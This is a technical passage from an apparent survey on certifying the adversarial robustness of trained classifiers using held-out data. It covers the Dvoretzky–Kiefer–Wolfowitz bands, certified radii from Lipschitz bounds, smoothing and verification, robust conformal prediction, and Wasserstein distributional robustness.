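The reason resembles the grid argument, but here no proof can avoid it. Among the thresholds where F is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about log₂ m matter, which is 13 for 10,000 examples. The sampling errors at thresholds far apart on this list depend on very different numbers of examples and are nearly independent. The largest of k independent normal errors, measured in standard deviations, grows like √(log k), which is √(log log m) when k is of order log m.

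The effect is small, since log log m is 2.2 for 10,000 examples and 2.6 for a million. It is compatible with Larsen and Schalburg's theorem, whose error also shrinks when few training examples have small margins. Their factor ln(e/E) is larger than log log(1/E) for every E, so it already covers the extra term needed to treat all error levels together.

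## 2018 to 2026: certifying a trained classifier at every budget with held-out data

A bound computed from training data needs many examples because it has to cover every classifier that training might have picked. Holding out some labelled examples until training is over avoids this. Because the classifier is then fixed and only the budget varies, an inequality from 1956 can cover all budgets with no more examples than a single budget would need. The hard part is then computing how large a change each held-out example can withstand.

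### Robust error as a distribution function

Write c for the critical budget of a fresh example, the smallest budget at which an attack on it can succeed. For a fixed classifier h,

R(h, ξ) = P( c ≤ ξ ).

As a function of ξ, the right-hand side is the cumulative distribution function of c.

Suppose five held-out examples have critical budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Their robust error is 20% for budgets below 0.1, 40% from 0.1, 80% from 0.3 and 100% from 0.8. The five critical budgets determine the sample's robust error at every budget, so bounding the true error curve becomes the familiar problem of estimating a distribution function from a sample.

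### One band for all budgets

Let R̂(ξ) be the share of the n held-out examples with a critical budget of at most ξ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h, ξ) ≤ R̂(ξ) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ) for every ξ ≥ 0.

This is the one-sided form of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The original 1956 version had an unspecified constant. In 1990, Pascal Massart found the best possible constant for failure probabilities up to one half. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, removed that restriction.

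The extra term equals the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single budget chosen in advance, which is 1.2 percentage points when n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. An excess of 10 points requires 150 held-out examples, compared with 57,085 training examples for the linear classifiers in the earlier calculation. For a linear classifier, the critical budget is easy to compute because it is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, or zero if the margin is negative. Bertolace and colleagues had about 2,000 test images per task in their 2024 experiments, which would have been enough to bound each classifier's robust error at every budget to within 2.7 points of the measured value.

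A learner who also wants a lower limit on the curve can use the two-sided form, which widens the band to 1.4 points on each side. The learner can also choose an error level, such as 30%, and use the band to find the largest budget at which robust error is guaranteed to stay below it. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) does the same operation when it uses the inequality to bound quantiles.

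### Why the band needs no log-log term

There is no capacity term because there is only one classifier. It is less obvious why there is no log-log term, since the band still covers infinitely many budgets, but Reeve's proof shows the reason.

Take n independent values with distribution function F, and let k(t) be the number of them that are at most t. If the threshold drops from t₁ to t₀, each of the k(t₁) values below the old threshold is also below the new one with probability F(t₀)/F(t₁). For any fixed a > 0, define

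M(t) = (1 + a/F(t))^(k(t)) / (1 + a)^n.

This quantity has mean 1 at every threshold. It is also a martingale as t falls, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. By Markov's inequality, M(t) reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ at any single threshold. Doob's maximal inequality, a standard result on martingales, gives the same δ for the largest value of M over all thresholds, so covering every threshold doesn't weaken the guarantee. A union bound over a grid gives a weaker guarantee because it ignores the heavy overlap between failures at different budgets.

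Reeve then chooses the value of a that suits the threshold where the sampling error is hardest to control, which gives a band of the same width everywhere. His argument limits how far the sample share can exceed the true share. Applying it to the examples that stay correctly classified, instead of those that fail, gives the upper bound on robust error.

Bartl and Mendelson proved that a band that narrows where errors are rare does need a double logarithm. Their constants are unspecified, but Reeve also gives a version with explicit constants, which replaces δ with δ/(2⌈log_β n⌉) for a free parameter β > 1. With β = 1.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.4 percentage points when the true robust error is 1% and 2.2 points when it is 50%. With these values, the adaptive band is narrower than the uniform one only when the robust error is below about 8%.

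### Keeping the data fresh

The inequality assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws and that the classifier does not depend on them. A curve computed from training images could be far too optimistic. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if the learner uses the held-out set to choose among several trained networks. A union bound can correct for this when there are only a few candidates. With 20 candidates, replacing δ with δ/20 raises the allowance from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

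Public benchmarks satisfy the condition only approximately, because researchers have used the same test images for years to decide which designs to keep. The data must also come from the distribution the classifier will face in use.

The guarantee applies to one trained network, not to the method that produced it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks that differ only in their random seed. A learner who retrains has to certify the new network separately, on data that did not influence the decision to retrain.

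### When the critical budget is out of reach

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that even deciding whether any change within a given budget causes a neural network to make a mistake is NP-hard, so verifiers either approximate or use much more computation. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake the ground truth that a security analyst wants to know.

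Fortunately, the band also works with a safe estimate. Suppose some method assigns each example a certified radius r that never exceeds its critical budget c. Every example with c ≤ ξ then also has r ≤ ξ, so

R(h, ξ) ≤ P( r ≤ ξ ) ≤ (share of held-out examples with r ≤ ξ) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

for all ξ at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A crude method raises the curve but does not invalidate it. The only conditions are that the radius is always safe and that the rule for computing it does not depend on the held-out sample.

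**Lipschitz bounds** give the radius that takes the least computation, which is the example's margin divided by the Lipschitz constant B, or zero if the prediction is wrong. One run of the network per example gives the whole curve. The band covers every threshold of the margin distribution, so B only sets the scale of the budget axis. If someone later proves a smaller B for the same network, rescaling the axis gives a better curve from the same data with the same δ.

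The table applies this to the certified accuracies of LipNeXt, the large Lipschitz network from 2026. The last column adds 1.2 percentage points to the certified error on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, assuming those images were not used to train or select the network.

| Euclidean budget | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed robust error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 16.2% |
| 36/255 | 73.2% | 28.0% |
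| 72/255 | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| 108/255 | 43.3% | 57.9% |

With 95% probability, all four figures and those for every budget in between hold simultaneously. Sampling error is a minor part of each figure. Most of the guaranteed error comes from images that the network misclassifies or that the Lipschitz bound cannot certify.

Randomised smoothing reaches larger budgets. With little noise, the smoothed network of Sun and colleagues certifies more CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 108/255 (about 0.42), but it needs thousands of noisy copies of each image to certify it.

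A smoothed certificate can also be wrong, because it is computed from a random sample of noisy copies. It is wrong when the certified radius exceeds the critical budget. This does not depend on ξ, so the same small correction covers the whole curve. If at most one certificate in a thousand is wrong on average, the correction adds 0.1 points at every budget. The guarantee applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which votes over all possible noise, and a deployed system only approximates that vote.

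**Formal verification** analyses the network's computations directly. Most verifiers check one input at one perturbation size and return yes or no. A yes from a sound verifier means that no attack up to that size exists. To get a radius, the learner can run a binary search over sizes, count every "unknown" as a no, and keep the largest size with a proof. Eight queries per example narrow the search to 1/256 of the range, so 10,000 examples require 80,000 verification runs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reduce this computation by analysing groups of inputs together. It uses complete verification, which settles every case, because incomplete methods may not show a network's true robustness.

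If a verifier fails to certify a robust input, the curve only becomes looser, but if it certifies a vulnerable input, the curve is invalid. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs networks and inputs of adjustable difficulty whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument. These instances help find robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify, but they cannot reveal false certifications because every instance is robust.

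*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* measures the density of adversarial inputs among all inputs within a given distance, which is an easier task. Its tool handles large networks within an hour. However, a low density does not make that distance safe, because an attacker needs only one adversarial input.

Attacks err in the opposite direction, so the distances they find give an error curve that is too low. The two-sided band turns this curve into a lower bound on the robust error. With the one-sided band, the attack distances give an upper bound on the error under that attack at every budget, but a stronger attack may cause more errors.

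### Counting words instead of measuring distance

The argument works for any budget where an adversary with a larger budget can do everything that an adversary with a smaller one can, because attacks on each example then succeed once the budget reaches some threshold. The budget need not be a distance. It could be the number of words an attacker may replace in a sentence, the number of pixels it may change, or the largest angle by which it may rotate an image.

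Suppose an adversary can attack a text classifier by replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list. The critical budget is the smallest number of replacements that causes a mistake. A sentence of 20 words with ten synonyms each has 200 variants with one replacement, 19,000 with two and 1.14 million with three. A learner could test all variants with up to two replacements and, if the classifier makes no mistakes, give the sentence a certified radius of three, since any successful attack must change at least three words. With 10,000 held-out sentences, the band is again 1.2 points wide, but the guarantee is uninformative for three or more replacements. The synonyms must also preserve the sentence's meaning, and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) points out how hard it is to define similar inputs formally.

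A learner who is unsure which norm applies needs a separate curve for each one. With four norms, setting each band's failure probability to δ/4 raises the allowance from 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Prediction sets under attack

An adversary can also try to cause a failure other than a wrong label. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee at all attack levels for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels with a guarantee that the set usually contains the right one.

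The method gives each possible label y of an input x a score s(x, y), which is high when the network's output makes the label implausible. It computes the scores of the true labels in a separate calibration set and uses them to pick a cut-off q. With 3,000 calibration examples and an allowed miss rate of 10%, q is the 2,701st smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most q. This set contains the true label with probability at least 90%, whatever the network and the data distribution, as long as the calibration and test examples are exchangeable (their order carries no information). The 90% is an average over inputs and calibration sets.

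An adversary can push the true label out of the set by raising its score above q. Most earlier work enlarges the sets until they keep their coverage at one chosen budget. Massena and colleagues also ask how much coverage the ordinary, smaller sets keep under attack.

Massena and colleagues found the same mistake in two earlier lower bounds on this coverage, Theorem 2 of Gendler and colleagues (2022) and part of a proposition by Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024). Gendler and colleagues compute their supposed lower bound from the calibration data, so it changes from one calibration set to the next, but the coverage probability it should bound is an average over calibration sets and therefore constant. If the true coverage under attack is 70% and the computed bound varies around 70%, the bound will often be too high. Their proof uses a lemma that holds only for a level fixed in advance. The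 error resembles overfitting, because the method uses the same data to choose the cut-off and to measure how well it works.

The correction is a separate evaluation set of n examples, independent of the calibration set. For each budget ξ, let Ĉ(ξ) be the share of evaluation examples whose true label stays in the set under every change of size at most ξ. A binomial confidence limit turns this share into a lower bound C⁻(ξ, δ′). It is one minus the largest miss rate at which so few misses would still have a probability of at least δ′. An analogous upper limit C⁺(ξ, δ′) uses the examples whose true label some permitted change can put into the set. Their Theorem 3.3 sets δ′ = δ/(2n − 2) and states that, for any attack, with probability at least 1 − δ,

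C⁻(ξ, δ′) ≤ coverage under attack at ξ ≤ C⁺(ξ, δ′) for all ξ > 0.

This guarantee is conditional on the calibration set, so it applies to the actual cut-off in use. The theorem assumes that the scores are continuous in the input and that the input space is closed and convex, though the images themselves need not form a convex set.

The proof takes the n − 1 budgets at which the true curve passes 1/n, 2/n and so on, and applies the binomial limit at each. There are two curves with n − 1 budgets each, which gives the factor 2n − 2. The true curve changes by at most 1/n between neighbouring budgets, so by monotonicity the bounds also hold between them if widened by 1/n on each side. The proofs in the appendix include this widening, but the main theorem omits it. For 5,000 examples it is 0.02 percentage points.

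Massena and colleagues describe their result as similar in spirit to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, but that inequality applies directly if an example's critical budget is defined as the point from which an attack can remove the true label from the prediction set. It avoids dividing δ by the number of examples and needs no continuity assumption. With their CIFAR-10 settings, n = 5,000 and δ = 0.0001, the two-sided DKW band has a margin of 3.1 percentage points at every coverage level. The margin of the published binomial bound is about 2.6 points when the observed coverage is 90% and 4.0 points when it is 50%. The published bound is therefore tighter at the high coverage most users will want, while DKW is tighter between roughly 20% and 80%.

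### What the conformal experiments found

To compute the curves, Massena and colleagues use networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their score is

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f_y(x) − b)/T ),

where f_y(x) is the network's output for label y, the sigmoid function squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and b and T are constants. The score changes by at most 1/(4T) per unit of input change, so a true label with score s stays in the set at every budget up to 4T(q − s). As with margins, a single run of the network gives the answer for all budgets.

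They repeated the audit on CIFAR-10 with 20 random pairs of calibration and evaluation sets, and on ImageNet with 15,000 calibration and 35,000 evaluation images. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz networks gave less pessimistic coverage curves than the verification method CROWN. But each method ran on its own kind of network, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the bounds and how much from the networks.

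The table compares methods on one network for the other task, which is enlarging the sets for a single budget. The target coverage is 90%. CAS is based on randomised smoothing.

| Data and budget | Method | Coverage | Labels per set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ξ = 0.03 | Lipschitz | 92.83% | 1.89 | 10 s per run |
| CIFAR-10, ξ = 0.03 | CAS | 94.60% | 2.30 | 2,615 s per run |
| ImageNet, ξ = 0.02 | Lipschitz | 97.4% | 111 | 0.012 s per image |
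| ImageNet, ξ = 0.02 | CAS | 100% | 1,000 | 7.92 s per image |

On CIFAR-10, both methods ran on the same network of 10.7 million parameters, on which CROWN ran out of memory. On ImageNet, where the networks differed, CAS always returned all 1,000 labels, which is valid but useless. The Lipschitz sets are much smaller, though 111 labels is still a vague answer for one photograph. CAS was so slow that Massena and colleagues tested it on only 500 ImageNet images. Testing so few images also widens the statistical band, which would be 5.5 points for 500 examples at δ = 0.05.

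Lipschitz networks also produce larger prediction sets when there is no attack. One of the CIFAR-10 networks classifies 72.6% of images correctly, and its sets contain 2.07 labels on average at about 90% coverage, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ResNet-50 with the usual softmax score. The budgets are also small. If both papers measure pixel values from 0 to 1, the budget of 0.03 is about a fifth of 36/255, the smallest nonzero budget in the LipNeXt results. The Lipschitz method currently handles only Euclidean budgets, although the coverage theorem holds for any norm.

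### An adversary who shifts the whole distribution

All these guarantees give the adversary the same budget for every example. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, instead limit the average size of the changes, typically measured by squared distance. If the average may be at most ρ = 0.01, the adversary can move every example by 0.1, or move 1% of examples by 1 and leave the rest alone. Formally, it may choose any distribution within Wasserstein cost ρ of the true one, where the Wasserstein cost is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other. An adversary that moves each example by at most ξ keeps the average squared distance at or below ξ², so a guarantee at ρ = ξ² covers it too.

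The bound replaces the limit on cost by a price λ per unit. For a loss ℓ and a cost function called cost, the penalised loss of an example z₀ is

φ_λ(z₀) = sup over z of [ ℓ(z) − λ · cost(z, z₀) ].

The adversary changes z₀ only as long as the gain in loss is worth the price. A duality theorem says that for every distribution, every ρ and every λ ≥ 0, the worst expected loss within cost ρ is at most λρ plus the expected value of φ_λ. Sinha and colleagues estimate that expected value from m training examples and get

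worst expected loss within ρ ≤ λρ + (1/m) Σᵢ φ_λ(zᵢ) + error term.

Their Theorem 3 states that, with high probability, this holds simultaneously for all classifiers in the class, all ρ ≥ 0 and all λ ≥ 0. The proof supports the claim for all classifiers and all ρ, but not for all λ at once. Randomness enters only through the average of φ_λ, which does not depend on ρ, so if the bound holds for one radius, it holds for every radius. The average does depend on λ, however, and the proof treats λ as fixed.

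The printed error term has a related problem: it multiplies the capacity of the class by λ. Measuring cost in units a hundred times smaller makes λ a hundred times smaller and leaves φ_λ unchanged, but it also shrinks the printed capacity term by a factor of 100. The factor of λ therefore cannot be right in general, and the corollary for classifiers with finitely many parameters omits it. The proof supports a bound that holds at all radii for one λ chosen in advance. A union bound over a list of values of λ extends it to a choice among them.

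For a fixed λ, the bound is linear in ρ with slope λ. On the training sample, it matches the true worst-case loss at one radius, the average transport cost of the penalised adversary's perturbations, and is looser at other radii. Computing φ_λ is easy only when λ is large enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss, which restricts efficient certificates to smooth networks and small to moderate attacks.

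An and Gao, in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, note that the error term in Sinha and colleagues' bound does not depend on the radius. Their own bound covers one small, fixed radius and adds to the ordinary generalisation gap a term that grows linearly with the radius, plus smaller terms. They present this as an improvement for small attacks. However, an error term that does not depend on the radius makes the older bound useful to a learner who wants to choose the radius later.

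Sinha and colleagues plotted their certificate against worst-case test loss on synthetic data and handwritten digits, and found it almost tight near the radius reached in training. But they left the error term out of the plots, and they say it may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest also evaluating the certificate on test examples. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and the classifier and penalty λ are fixed, Hoeffding's inequality then replaces the error term with 1.2 points for 10,000 held-out examples, and the certificate still covers every radius. Using a list of 100 values of λ raises this to 1.95 points.

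When the loss is the error rate, critical budgets give a better answer. The following argument is a derivation, not a published theorem. An adversary with a limited average squared perturbation size does best to attack the examples with the smallest critical budgets first. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of held-out examples wrong and the other 90% have a critical budget of 0.5. Each successful attack uses a squared perturbation size of 0.25, so an average of 0.01 allows attacks on 4% of examples, and the worst error on the sample is 14%.

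Under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band, the true distribution has at most 1.2 percentage points more probability below any threshold than the sample does. In the worst case, all of this extra probability belongs to examples that are misclassified without any perturbation, so the true worst-case error is at most 14% + 1.2% = 15.2%. The same 1.2-point margin is enough at every ρ, and certified radii can again replace the critical budgets. One set of held-out radii therefore bounds the error for every per-example budget and every average budget together, with a single failure probability.
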